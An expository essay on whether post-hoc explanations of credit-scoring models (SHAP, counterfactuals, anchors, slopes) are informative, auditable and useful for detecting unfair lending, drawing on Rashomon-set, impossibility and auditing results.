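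In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) study the largest possible Rashomon set, which can include models of any kind. They treat two models as the same if they make the same prediction about everyone, so there are $2^{1000}$ possible models for 1,000 applicants. They prove that the number of models within the tolerance grows very quickly as the tolerance increases, and that with enough data the average model in the set is as inaccurate as the tolerance allows.

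To see why in a simplified case, suppose that changing any of the best model's decisions on 1,000 applicants adds one mistake. If the bank allows one extra mistake, it has 1,000 alternatives to the best model. If it allows ten, which is a tolerance of 1%, it has more than $10^{23}$, and about 99% of them make all ten extra mistakes. Ordinary training could never produce most of these models, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, so the count is an upper limit on the bank's options. It also leaves out models that reach the same decisions for different reasons, which may matter more for explanations.

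### When a flattering explanation reflects a better model

A well-meaning bank can use the same freedom to treat people better. If two models predict repayment equally well, the bank should use the one that refuses fewer women who would have repaid. It could also choose a model that relies on things applicants can change, so that those it refuses have a realistic way to get a loan next time.

US law gives lenders a reason to look for such models. Dai and colleagues describe three steps in a case about unequal lending outcomes. First, the plaintiff shows that the bank approves loans for different groups at different rates. The bank can then argue that its model is a business necessity, usually because it is the most accurate one available. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory model would have met the bank's needs. Some lenders already search for less discriminatory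 models, and the computer scientist Emily Black and her colleagues suggest that courts could read the law as requiring companies to do so.

Dai and colleagues find that a bank has to search deliberately for the fairest model in the Rashomon set, because a model picked at random from the set is much less fair. A bank that looks only at accuracy is therefore unlikely to find the fairest one. Similarly, a bank that searches for a clean explanation will probably find one, but there is no particular reason to expect its model to be fairer.

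Looking at explanations when choosing a model is not suspicious in itself. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) recommend using explanations to choose among models with similar predictions, since these models can differ in whether they use protected features such as race. If a bank has two equally accurate models and one of them relies on applicants' ethnicity, it would be strange to ignore that.

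The two-feature example shows why you can't tell from the explanation alone whether a group is better off. If the bank switches from the most accurate model to the income-only model, it can truthfully tell every applicant that her postcode had no effect on her score. But how the switch changes the gap in average scores between groups depends on how the groups differ.

| Group with lower scores | How far its average income is below the other group's | How far its average postcode income is below the other group's | Gap under the most accurate model | Gap under the income-only model |
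|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority that lives mostly in poor areas | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A minority equally far behind on both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Women who live in the same areas as men but earn less | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The first group gains from the change, the second is no better off on average, and the gap between men and women doubles. The explanations make the model look equally good in each case. An attribution of zero for the postcode is good evidence that the model doesn't use the postcode, provided the bank used Kernel SHAP's rule and compared applicants with the whole population. It is very little evidence of whether the model is fair to a particular group.

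To find out whether the bank's choice of model helped a group, an examiner has to compare the model's gap in approval rates with the gaps of other accurate models the bank could have used. The choice helped if the bank's model has a smaller gap. She needs at least one alternative model for this comparison, such as the most accurate one the bank trained. She can measure the gaps on applicants she has chosen herself, as Bordt and colleagues recommend. She should also measure them among people who would have repaid, because a model can close the overall gap and still wrongly refuse more people from one group than from the other. If the rejected models had similar gaps but explanations that made the bank look worse, the bank probably gained more from its choice than the applicants did.

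The accuracy of the chosen model can also help show why the provider chose it. In the two-feature example, a bank with a million applicants that cared only about prediction would choose a value of $a$ very close to one half. If it uses the income-only model instead, it gave up some accuracy for another reason. It may have sincerely wanted to stop penalizing people for where they live, or it may have wanted the explanation that the income-only model produces. If the bank gave up accuracy without narrowing any gap between groups, an examiner has grounds to suspect that it wanted the explanation.

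All of this assumes that the explanation describes the model correctly. Rawal and colleagues propose a check called AXE. For each applicant, it takes the features that the explanation ranks as most important and finds the real people in a dataset who are most like her on those features alone. It then uses the model's decisions about those people to predict its decision about her. If the explanation picked out the right features, the prediction should usually be correct. AXE never feeds made-up applicants to the model, so its result doesn't change if the model behaves differently on unrealistic inputs.

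AXE was tested on ten models that relied on race or sex but had been altered to mislead LIME or SHAP. Explanations that named the protected feature scored between 0.955 and 1.000, and those that named a harmless decoy scored between 0.680 and 0.765, so AXE ranked the correct explanation first in all ten cases. Two older measures, which change the inputs and measure how the output changes, were wrong about half the time.

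The check would probably be less decisive with correlated features. Suppose income and postcode have a correlation of 0.95, and the bank uses the income-only model and approves everyone with an above-average score. An explanation that wrongly identified the postcode as the important feature would still score about 0.90, because people in richer postcodes nearly always have above-average incomes. A correct explanation would score close to 1, so AXE could still rank it first if the dataset were large enough. But an examiner who saw only the wrong explanation and its score of 0.90 might well accept it.

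## What does a single explanation reveal about a complex model?

Suppose the bank acts in good faith. It uses the model it would have used anyway, computes one explanation exactly, and sends it to the applicant. Günther and colleagues argue that she still learns nothing about the model beyond her own score if the model is complicated enough.

The title *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* overstates the paper's results. More than half of the results describe cases where an explanation is informative, and in some of these cases the model can be arbitrarily complex.

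### What an explanation rules out

Before the bank replies, the applicant may know what kind of model it uses, such as a decision tree that asks at most three questions in a row. Call the set of all such models $\mathcal{F}$. Her score rules out every model that would have scored her differently, and the explanation may rule out more. If $f$ is the bank's model, $x_0$ is the applicant and $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$ is the explanation, the models left at each stage are

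$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

An explanation is trivial if it rules out no models, as when the bank makes it up without looking at the model or just repeats the score. But ruling out a few models isn't worth much if models of every sort remain. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if the set of remaining models has lower Rademacher complexity than the original set.

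Rademacher complexity is a set's ability to fit pure noise. Pick $n$ applicants at random and flip a coin for each, writing down +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then search the set for the model whose scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, best match the coins. The coins have nothing to do with the applicants, so a good match shows only that the set is flexible. The complexity is the average quality of the best match:

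$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{c_1\,g(x_1) + \dots + c_n\,g(x_n)}{n}\right]$$

where $c_i$ is the coin for applicant $x_i$, and the average is over all the ways of drawing the applicants and tossing the coins.

Take two applicants. If the set contains every possible model, one of them always matches both coins, and the complexity is 1. If it contains only models that give everyone the same score, the best match is perfect when the coins agree and zero when they differ, so the complexity is 0.5. A set with a single model in it has a complexity of 0, because that model is wrong about the coins as often as it is right. An explanation is informative if

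$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

### How far a slope reaches

The simplest explanation to test is the slope, or gradient. The bank scores applicants from 0 to 1 and lends to anyone who scores 0.5 or above. Let $f(x)$ be the applicant's score if her income rises by $x$ units of £10,000. Her current score is $f(0) = 0.4$, and the bank tells her that the slope there is 0.1. Would another £10,000 get her the loan?

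A straight line would take her to exactly 0.5. But for any number $y$, the model

$$f(x) = 0.4 + 0.1x + (y - 0.5)x^2$$

gives her the same score and the same slope, and has $f(1) = y$. The bank's explanation would be the same whether the extra income raised her score to 0.9 or lowered it to 0.1.

She can say much more if she knows that the model's slope changes slowly. If the model's second derivative never exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the score differs from the straight line by at most $Mx^2/2$. With $M = 0.1$, $f(1)$ is within 0.05 of 0.5.

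Günther and colleagues prove the negative result for all differentiable models. They start with the model that best matches the coins among those that give the applicant the right score. Its slope at the applicant probably differs from the one in the explanation, so they bend the model in a neighbourhood around her until the two slopes agree. The randomly drawn applicants are not exactly like her, so they can always make the neighbourhood small enough to exclude them all. The altered model therefore agrees with the explanation and matches the coins as well as before. The slope is uninformative because requiring a model to match it does not reduce the complexity.

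The slope at one point reveals little about the model elsewhere unless there is a limit on how fast the slope can change. A limit on the slope itself is not enough. Suppose the applicant knows that the slope is always between −0.3 and 0.3. Then she knows that $f(1)$ is between 0.1 and 0.7 before she sees any explanation. Learning that the slope is 0.1 at her own input hardly narrows this range, because the slope could change to 0.3 or −0.3 immediately afterwards.

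A model can also be simple overall and still have slopes that are useless for explaining it. The function $0.4 + 0.1x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$ never differs from the line $0.4 + 0.1x$ by more than 0.001, but its slope at 0 is 1.1, eleven times the slope of the line.

Even an informative explanation may not be enough to act on. With $M = 0.1$, the lowest score she could have after a raise of $x$ is $0.4 + 0.1x - 0.05x^2$, which never gets above 0.45, so no raise, however large, is guaranteed to get her the loan. If $M$ were 0.02, a raise of about £11,300 would guarantee it. Both cases count as informative under the definition, which requires only that the complexity falls, by any amount. Günther and colleagues leave it to future work to say how slowly a model's slopes must change for them to be useful in practice.

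### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

An anchor is a rule with a precision, such as "95% of people with an income below £32,000 and a missed payment get the same decision as you". The table shows when each kind of explanation is informative.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | any differentiable function | both the slope and its rate of change are limited |
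| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the depth is limited |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the depth is limited |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | it covers a measurable share of people |
| Any counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the depth is limited, or the score can change only at a limited rate |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | always, for the kinds of model in this table |

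SHAP can also fail, although this is less obvious because it uses the model's scores for the whole population, so changing the model only near the applicant would not be enough. With Kernel SHAP's rule for absent features, her attributions depend only on the average score and on the scores of people, real or made up, who share at least one exact value with her. A tree with unlimited splits can put everyone who earns exactly £30,000 on a separate branch and give them whatever scores produce the desired attributions, affecting hardly anyone else.

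The same is true of models that add up a separate part for each feature. SHAP describes those parts exactly, but if each part can change abruptly at any value, knowing how an income of £30,000 affects the score reveals nothing about the effect of an income of £30,001.

This proof requires features that vary continuously, so it doesn't directly cover the yes-or-no facts in a bank's records, such as whether someone has missed a payment. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is informative when a model's score depends only on which of a few known ranges each feature falls in, provided that every combination of ranges occurs in the population.

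The proofs for shallow trees and for known ranges show only that SHAP reveals information about the average score, which is little use to an applicant contesting a refusal. Her SHAP attributions add up to her score minus the average score, so if she scores 30 and her attributions add up to −35, the average applicant must score 65. A shallow tree can give only a few different scores, so requiring it to match the coins restricts what its average can be.

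A counterfactual reduces the flexibility of a decision tree with limited depth. A tree with at most three yes-or-no questions on any path has at most eight endpoints. The applicant's refusal uses one, which leaves seven for everyone else. The counterfactual has a different decision, so it needs a separate endpoint, which leaves six. A tree of unlimited depth could add another endpoint.

A limit on how fast the score can change extends the decision for a counterfactual to nearby inputs. In the worked example, the refused applicant would have scored 70 with an income of £45,000. If £1,000 of income can never change the score by more than 4 points, she would get the loan at any income from £40,000 to £50,000. To work out this range, she needs to know the counterfactual's score as well as the decision. The search that Wachter and colleagues described looks for a counterfactual with a chosen score,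 and if the bank chooses a score just above the threshold, the range is tiny. At a score of 51, it would be £250 on either side.

If the bank could prove that its counterfactual was the nearest one, the applicant would also know that the bank refuses everyone whose case is closer to hers than the counterfactual is. This covers a whole region of cases, so it is informative about even the most complicated models in the table. In practice, the software searches for a nearby case with a different decision but doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest.

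### Attributions and particular questions

Informativeness doesn't depend on what the recipient wants to know. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) instead start from a specific question, such as whether raising a feature would raise the score, and ask whether an attribution can answer it.

Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. First, the attributions must add up to the model's score for the case minus its average score over the reference data. Second, if the model is a sum of parts that each depend on one feature, each feature must get the same attribution it would get if its part were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slopes along a path from a reference point to the case it explains.

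The problem already appears with one feature. Suppose a quarter of the reference data has each of these incomes.

| Income | £25,000 | £30,000 | £35,000 | £60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score under model A | 30 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| Score under model B | 50 | 40 | 30 | 80 |

An applicant who earns £30,000 scores 40 under two loan models, A and B. The average score is 50 under both, so her income gets an attribution of 40 − 50 = −10 under each. Earning another £5,000 would get her the loan under model A but lower her score to 30 under model B.

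Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can always happen if the models are flexible enough. Choose any two ways the score might behave near the applicant. There are two models that behave in those ways and give the feature the same attribution, because you can adjust the scores far away from her until the averages come out right. For any rule that goes from the attribution to an answer, they then show that

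$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here sensitivity is the rule's lowest probability of detecting the behaviour in question across all models that have it. Specificity is the lowest probability, across all models with the contrasting behaviour, that the rule correctly indicates that the behaviour in question is absent. By these measures, the rule does no better than a coin toss, and its worst-case likelihood ratio is at most 1.

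The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the applicant and that some of the reference data lies outside the neighbourhood she is asking about. It also assumes that the class of models can combine any of the local behaviours in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which is true of moderately sized neural networks but not of linear models. The theorem still holds when there is a limit on how fast the score can change, although such a limit does make counterfactuals informative.

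For small enough changes to a feature, the slope always shows whether the score is sensitive to them, while SHAP can still be no better than guessing. SHAP also depends on the model's scores for people whose features are very different from those of the person being explained.

The failure also occurs with ordinary models. Suppose we explain the curves $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the reference data have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. If $a = 1$, the curve is rising there, but the attribution is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. The attribution and the slope have opposite signs whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for curves like these, with suitable reference data, the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

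They also tested ordinary neural networks on eight standard datasets, five of them tables, including one of credit applications. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded what the model did. They then checked whether the attributions could have predicted whether it was better to raise or lower the feature, and whether the model was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Slopes and a version of LIME that sampled only close to the case did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but no method did so on images.

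SHAP was arguably never meant to answer these questions. It divides up the gap between the applicant's score and the average score in the reference data, and model B does score her 10 points below that average. But people use it to answer them anyway. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for patients' survival.

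Other work finds that attributions can fail even in easy conditions. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) reports that Shapley values and LIME can't reliably detect locally important features, even with exact computation and independent features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a more discouraging theorem than Bilodeau and colleagues' in one respect, since it shows that one number per feature can't capture even some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. The paper proposes giving numbers to groups of features instead. A simple model may therefore be necessary for useful attributions but not sufficient.

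Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question and then running the model many times to answer it. Suppose the output never changes faster than a feature does, and you want to know whether changing that feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials would detect this 92% of the time with no false alarms. For ten features that can change together, they estimate that roughly 20,000 trials are needed, which is easy for a developer but not for the refused applicant.

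### What the worst case leaves out

Günther and colleagues conclude that "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from current local explanations unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. This conclusion is stronger than their theorems support.

The anchor counts as uninformative for deep trees because its 5% of exceptions could be any of the applicants who fit the rule. When you calculate Rademacher complexity, you draw the applicants first and then look for the model that best matches their coin flips, so you can always find a tree that has those particular people among its exceptions. But a real bank fixes its model before an examiner draws anyone. If she then draws people at random from those who fit the rule, she should expect 95% of them to get the same decision, however complicated the model is. She learns this from the anchor, and it could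 matter a great deal to her.

SHAP likewise reveals the average score even when the model is a tree of unlimited depth. A surrogate with a verified fidelity of 95% would also fail the definition for such trees, yet it limits how far the model's gap in approval rates can differ from the surrogate's. Explanations can therefore provide information about averages and proportions however complex the model is. But this information can't guarantee the applicant how the model would treat one particular person, such as herself with a higher income, which is usually what she wants to know.

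The definition also doesn't account for how likely each model is. Suppose the applicant is 90% sure that the bank's model bends slowly enough for the limit of 0.1 to hold, and seeing the slope doesn't change her mind. Then she should be at least 90% sure that another £10,000 would take her score to between 0.45 and 0.55. The theorem is still true, but it concerns what she can conclude if she allows for every differentiable model, however unlikely.

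Background beliefs don't always make an explanation informative. Most people would guess that the bank uses model A because lenders seldom penalise a higher income, but the attribution adds nothing to that guess, since it is −10 under both models. SHAP also did little better than chance on local questions about the networks that Bilodeau and colleagues tested, even though these came from ordinary training and not from a search for awkward cases. But the better results for slopes on some tables suggest that trained models are often smoother than the worst case.

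How much the applicant can rely on such beliefs depends on the setting. The bank's developer knows how she trained the model and can test how smooth it is. The applicant doesn't know how it was trained or how smooth it is, and the bank may have picked it partly for its explanations. The worst case is a better guide for the applicant than for the developer. It is still pessimistic, because a bank that makes money from accurate predictions wouldn't use just any function that fits its explanation.

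### Explanations that cover a region

Anchors without exceptions and nearest counterfactuals are informative about complicated models because they describe a region rather than a single point. The bank can make other explanations informative too by guaranteeing how far they hold. Günther and colleagues prove this for slopes. Even when the slope alone would not be informative, the explanation becomes informative if the bank also guarantees a limit on how fast the slope changes within some distance of the applicant.

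*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a document that someone without training could read. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and tells her that $14,000 would have been enough. She works out that if her income rises to $55,000, she can save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34.

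Her plan assumes that the higher income won't count against her, that being two years older won't matter, and that having more than $14,000 would be at least as good as having exactly that amount. A true counterfactual doesn't guarantee any of these assumptions. In a real random forest shown in the paper, increasing the hours worked beyond the counterfactual value turns the approval back into a refusal.

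An explanation card would state which of these assumptions hold. The sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit records, advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and put 100 DM in it. According to the card, the advice stays valid as long as the savings are above 100 DM and the applicant doesn't open a checking account. The card also lists housing and other credits as making no difference, and a change of job or in the number of dependants as something that might alter the decision.

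Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if it comes with either a region around the counterfactual in which everyone gets the loan, or a region around the applicant in which the same change would turn everyone's refusal into an approval. A counterfactual with neither is uninformative.

SHAP attributions need more supporting information. In one of their examples, a doctor looks at a heart patient's attribution for age alongside those of the 50 most similar patients. The attributions rise with age, so the model seems to treat older patients as higher risk, but when the researchers changed only this patient's age, the predicted risk went down. Changing the age can also change the attributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, which the age plot doesn't show. Their card adds two lines to the plot, marking the largest and smallest changes in the prediction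 when age varies for every patient in the region. If the lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to read the plot as the effect of age.

The plot can be trusted only where the model is close to a sum of separate parts, one for each feature, and the theorem behind this is weak when there are many features. If each attribution typically differs by 0.01 from what its own feature would predict, a model with 20 features could differ from such a sum by a typical error of up to 0.2, on a score that runs from 0 to 1.

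In 2025, Günther and colleagues found it hard to imagine that local explanations in their current form would be appropriate under the EU's AI Act, but they left open whether additional information could make them appropriate. The 2026 paper argues that explanation cards, which supply such information, could help companies meet the Act's transparency requirements. Nobody has yet shown that applicants understand the cards, and the paper leaves user studies to future work.

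A region can also be too small to be useful. A counterfactual that holds only for incomes between £45,000 and £45,001 meets the definition of informative but doesn't help the applicant, though she would see from the card how narrow the range is. If the bank chooses which region to report, it can pick one that leaves out the feature in dispute.

The promise is still useful in an adversarial setting because it can be shown to be false. If the bank says that everyone in a region gets the loan, a single refused applicant from that region disproves it, whereas no other applicant's decision could contradict an attribution of −10 on its own. Someone has to look for that applicant, though, and *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves bounds on how many queries such checks take.

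## Can a recipient check an explanation, and is it still needed after the check?

The refused applicant can check very little by herself. She can see whether the bank's letter describes her application and whether its reasons fit a refusal, but a made-up explanation could pass both tests. To find out whether the explanation is related to the model at all, someone has to see the model's decisions on other applicants.

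Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner can check an explanation only by querying the model, which means submitting applications and seeing what it decides. But if she can query the model, she no longer needs the bank's explanation. Suppose she wants to know whether the model treats women worse than men. The bank has no reason to pick an explanation that would show this, but she can submit applications she has collected independently and compare the approval rates for men and women.

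Bordt and colleagues apply the argument to two levels of access. At the lower level, the examiner can submit any hypothetical application and get back a decision and an explanation, but she can't see the code or the training data. She can test whether the explanations are consistent, for instance by checking that two nearly identical applicants get similar ones. At the higher level, she sees everything, so she can retrain the model and generate her own explanations. Even then, she has no correct explanation to compare with the bank's. They advise her to ignore the bank's explanations at both levels, though they don't claim that queries can settle every legal question.

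The examiner can still use explanation methods herself. Bordt and colleagues accept that her tests may resemble explanation algorithms, but say the important thing is that she designs and runs them. If she runs SHAP with reference data she chose, she is in much the same position as the bank's developer.

### Pooling letters from many applicants

Even if the bank doesn't let outsiders submit hypothetical applications, refused and successful applicants could pool their letters, perhaps through a charity, and check each explanation against the decisions other people received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg work out how many letters this would take.

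They treat a local explanation of applicant $x$ as a region $R_x$ around her and a simple classifier $g_x$ that is supposed to match the model $f$ inside it. For example, the bank might write, "We refuse everyone who earns less than £32,000 and has missed a payment." The region is everyone who fits that description, and the classifier refuses them all. The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the explanation gives the wrong decision:

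$$L(x) = \Pr\bigl[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\bigr]$$

The examiner picks a threshold $\gamma$, say 10%, above which she considers an explanation unacceptable. The explainability loss is the share of applicants who get an unacceptable explanation:

$$L_\gamma = \Pr\bigl[L(x) \ge \gamma\bigr]$$

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this to the average local loss because an average can't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

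The number of letters needed depends mainly on the locality $\lambda$, the share of all applicants who fall in the smallest region. Suppose the examiner tests one explanation on 50 people from its region. If the explanation is wrong for 10% of the people in that region, the probability that her 50 include an exception is 99.5%. But she has to wait until 50 people from the region turn up among the letters.

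| Share of applicants in the region | Letters needed to expect 50 people from it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 50,000 |
| One in a million | 50 million |

The theorems make this precise. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the relative error the examiner will tolerate in the threshold and $\epsilon_2$ the error she will tolerate in her estimate of the explainability loss. Leaving out logarithmic factors, she has enough letters if their number is around

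$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

In the other direction, let $\epsilon$ be the larger of the two tolerances. For any auditing method, there is a model and a set of explanations on which it fails at least a third of the time if the number of letters is below

$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. When the tolerances are small, both expressions grow roughly as $1/\lambda$.

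Combining evidence from thousands of explanations doesn't get round this if the examiner has only one other person in each region. Suppose that in the first case every explanation is wrong about 10% of its region, and in the second case half of the explanations are perfect and the rest are wrong about 20%. With a threshold of 15%, the explainability loss is zero in the first case and 50% in the second. But if she sees one other person per region, 10% of them will contradict the explanation in both cases. She needs at least two people from the same region to tell the cases apart. The proof of the lower bound uses harder cases, in which she learns nothing until she has many people from the same region.

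### How small the regions are

Regions can be extremely small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres of nearly the same size. The model gives one decision on the inner and outer spheres and the opposite decision on the middle one. A linear explanation separates the two decisions with a flat boundary, which works only in a patch so small that the spheres are nearly flat. They prove that for a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation that covers a ball around it is either wrong about at least a sixth of the ball or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, about as many as the bank's model has, that limit is one person in 1.2 billion, so the examiner would need over a billion letters to expect one other person in the region.

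This loan model is unrealistic, and a smoother one would allow larger regions. But the problem extends beyond spheres. *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (Nagarajan and Li, 2021) also finds that the more complex a function is, the smaller the neighbourhoods in which linear explanations can approximate it.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users are "never in the position to audit explanations" in typical high-dimensional settings. This conclusion seems too strong for two reasons.

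First, catching a bank that makes up its explanations takes far fewer letters than estimating the explainability loss. Suppose every region covers one applicant in a million ($\lambda = 10^{-6}$). With 10,000 letters, there are about 100 million ways to pair one person's explanation with another person's decision, and in about 100 of these pairs the second person will fall inside the first person's region. If the explanations were wrong for half the applicants in their regions, about 50 of those 100 decisions would contradict them. The number of letters needed grows as $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ for this test and as $1/\lambda$ for estimating the loss. The test can show that there are many errors, but not how they are spread across explanations.

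Second, the bank's explanations don't have to be so local. Checking a rule that covers 5% of applicants takes only about a thousand letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg themselves say that anchors can be auditable on tabular data with few features. A regulator could require the bank to state the region each explanation covers and to make that region reasonably large.

Without such a requirement, the examiner often wouldn't know the region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat LIME and slopes as if they came with a stated region, but a bank that uses them need not state one, and could dismiss any contradictory decision as lying outside it. SHAP doesn't fit the framework, since it isn't clear what region or classifier a set of Shapley values corresponds to. They also stress that an explanation must pass their audit to be trusted, but that passing isn't enough. An explanation can match the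 model everywhere in its region and still mislead people in some other way.

The framework also assumes that the letters come from randomly drawn applicants. If the examiner can choose her queries, she can make up 50 realistic applicants inside the region, however small it is, and the $1/\lambda$ problem disappears. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the only solution is to give the auditor more access to the model. But according to Bordt and colleagues, this access makes the explanations redundant.

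### Explanations that contradict each other

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns a man away because of the colour of his skin but blames his shoes. The man can check that he is wearing those shoes, but not whether the bouncer turns away everyone who wears them.

Suppose the bank lends to men who earn at least £25,000 and to women who earn at least £40,000. A woman on £30,000 applies. The bank can hide its use of sex as follows:

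1. Run the real model and refuse her.
2. Invent a second model that ignores sex and also refuses her, such as one that lends to anyone who earns at least £40,000.
3. Explain the second model and send her that explanation with the refusal.

When a man on £30,000 applies, the bank invents a different model, one that lends to anyone who earns at least £25,000. Each letter is consistent with the decision it explains. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that nobody can detect the invention from one explanation. The bank can easily find a model to justify refusing the woman, because any model that ignores sex and refuses her will do. Half of all models that ignore sex refuse her, since each either refuses or accepts her.

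If a bank refuses a woman and accepts a man who is otherwise the same, their two letters can reveal that it considered sex, because no single model that ignores sex could make both decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they match on every legitimate feature but get different decisions. They prove that a model has at least one incoherent pair if and only if it uses a forbidden feature.

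To see how hard these pairs are to find, they trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data and treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner as forbidden features. They took 50 real profiles and replaced each person's forbidden features with those of the other 49. Replacing all four changed the decision 4.25% of the time, while replacing only sex and marital status changed it 0.27% of the time. They estimate that a user would need to test 160 pairs for all four features together, and 2,555 for sex and marital status, to be 99% confident that a model didn't discriminate. Calculating from the average rates alone would give lower numbers, about 110 and 1,700.

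Le Merrer and Trédan take these figures as evidence that detection is hard. It is hard for an applicant, particularly if the bank blocks anyone who sends many queries, but a regulator could submit 2,555 pairs of applications in an afternoon. The examiner changes the sex on an application and compares the decisions, as Bordt and colleagues recommend, without using the bank's explanations.

The letters are more useful when nobody can submit hypothetical applications. Real applicants rarely match on every legitimate feature, so a charity with a few thousand letters might not find any incoherent pair. Other people can expose a lie much more easily if the bank states a general rule. If it tells the woman that it refuses everyone who earns less than £40,000, any borrower who earns £35,000 disproves the explanation, whatever his debts or job.

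### Explanations that save queries

The strongest reply to the redundancy argument is that an examiner who can query the model may need fewer queries if she also gets explanations. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study an examiner who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature, meaning that changing only that feature sometimes changes the decision.

She could test random pairs of applications that differ only in that feature. If 1% of such pairs get different decisions, she needs about 460 pairs to have a 99% chance of finding one. The test works for any model and needs no explanations.

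If the model is linear, one counterfactual is enough. Suppose the bank standardizes an applicant's income ($x_1$) and the average income in her postcode ($x_2$), and lends if

$$0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 \ge 0$$

An applicant whose income and postcode's income are both one standard deviation below average has a score of −1.4. The shortest path to the boundary follows the direction of the weights, raising her income by 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84 standard deviations and her postcode's income by 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12. These changes are in the same ratio as the weights, so the examiner learns the features' relative weights from one explanation. If the bank's model ignored postcodes, the nearest counterfactual would leave her postcode's income unchanged. By comparison, the number of queries needed to learn a linear model from decisions alone grows in proportion to the number of features.

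This is a large reduction, but it requires the examiner to know that the model is linear and the bank to report the nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance, with every feature allowed to change. Counterfactuals meant as advice usually hold sex and age fixed, so they would be useless for this test. A bank with a linear model could publish its weights instead.

An anchor can be true without reducing the number of queries an examiner needs. In the example above, someone who is two standard deviations below average on both features must get the same decision as someone who is one below on both, because doubling both features doubles the score. An anchor that covered only such people would add nothing to what the examiner could work out from the original decision. Yadav and colleagues prove that, with worst-case anchors of this kind, their method needs about as many queries as one that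 uses no explanations. On the Adult census data, however, more typical anchors, which cover a box around the applicant, more than halved the number of queries needed to learn a linear model to the same accuracy.

For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues use the path of questions that led to the decision as the explanation. If the path includes the feature, the examiner has her answer. If it doesn't, she changes one of the values on the path to reach a different branch and asks again. In the worst case she has to explore the whole tree, but on average she needed far fewer queries.

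| Data and feature tested | Maximum depth of tree | Nodes that use the feature | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 9 | 3 of 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit default, sex | 9 | 3 of 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, sex | 15 | 20 of 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 15 | 57 of 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

So an explanation can still be useful after it has been checked. It is most useful when queries are expensive or the bank limits how many the examiner can make. If she can make a thousand queries for almost nothing, she gains little from reducing them to 54.

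### If the provider may be lying

All of these savings depend on the bank answering honestly. Yadav and colleagues state this assumption at the start and then consider what happens if the bank is dishonest.

If the bank answers every query with a model other than the one it actually uses, the examiner can't tell. One proposed solution is for the bank to hand its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries instead. Cryptographic proof that the bank ran the right model might serve the same purpose.

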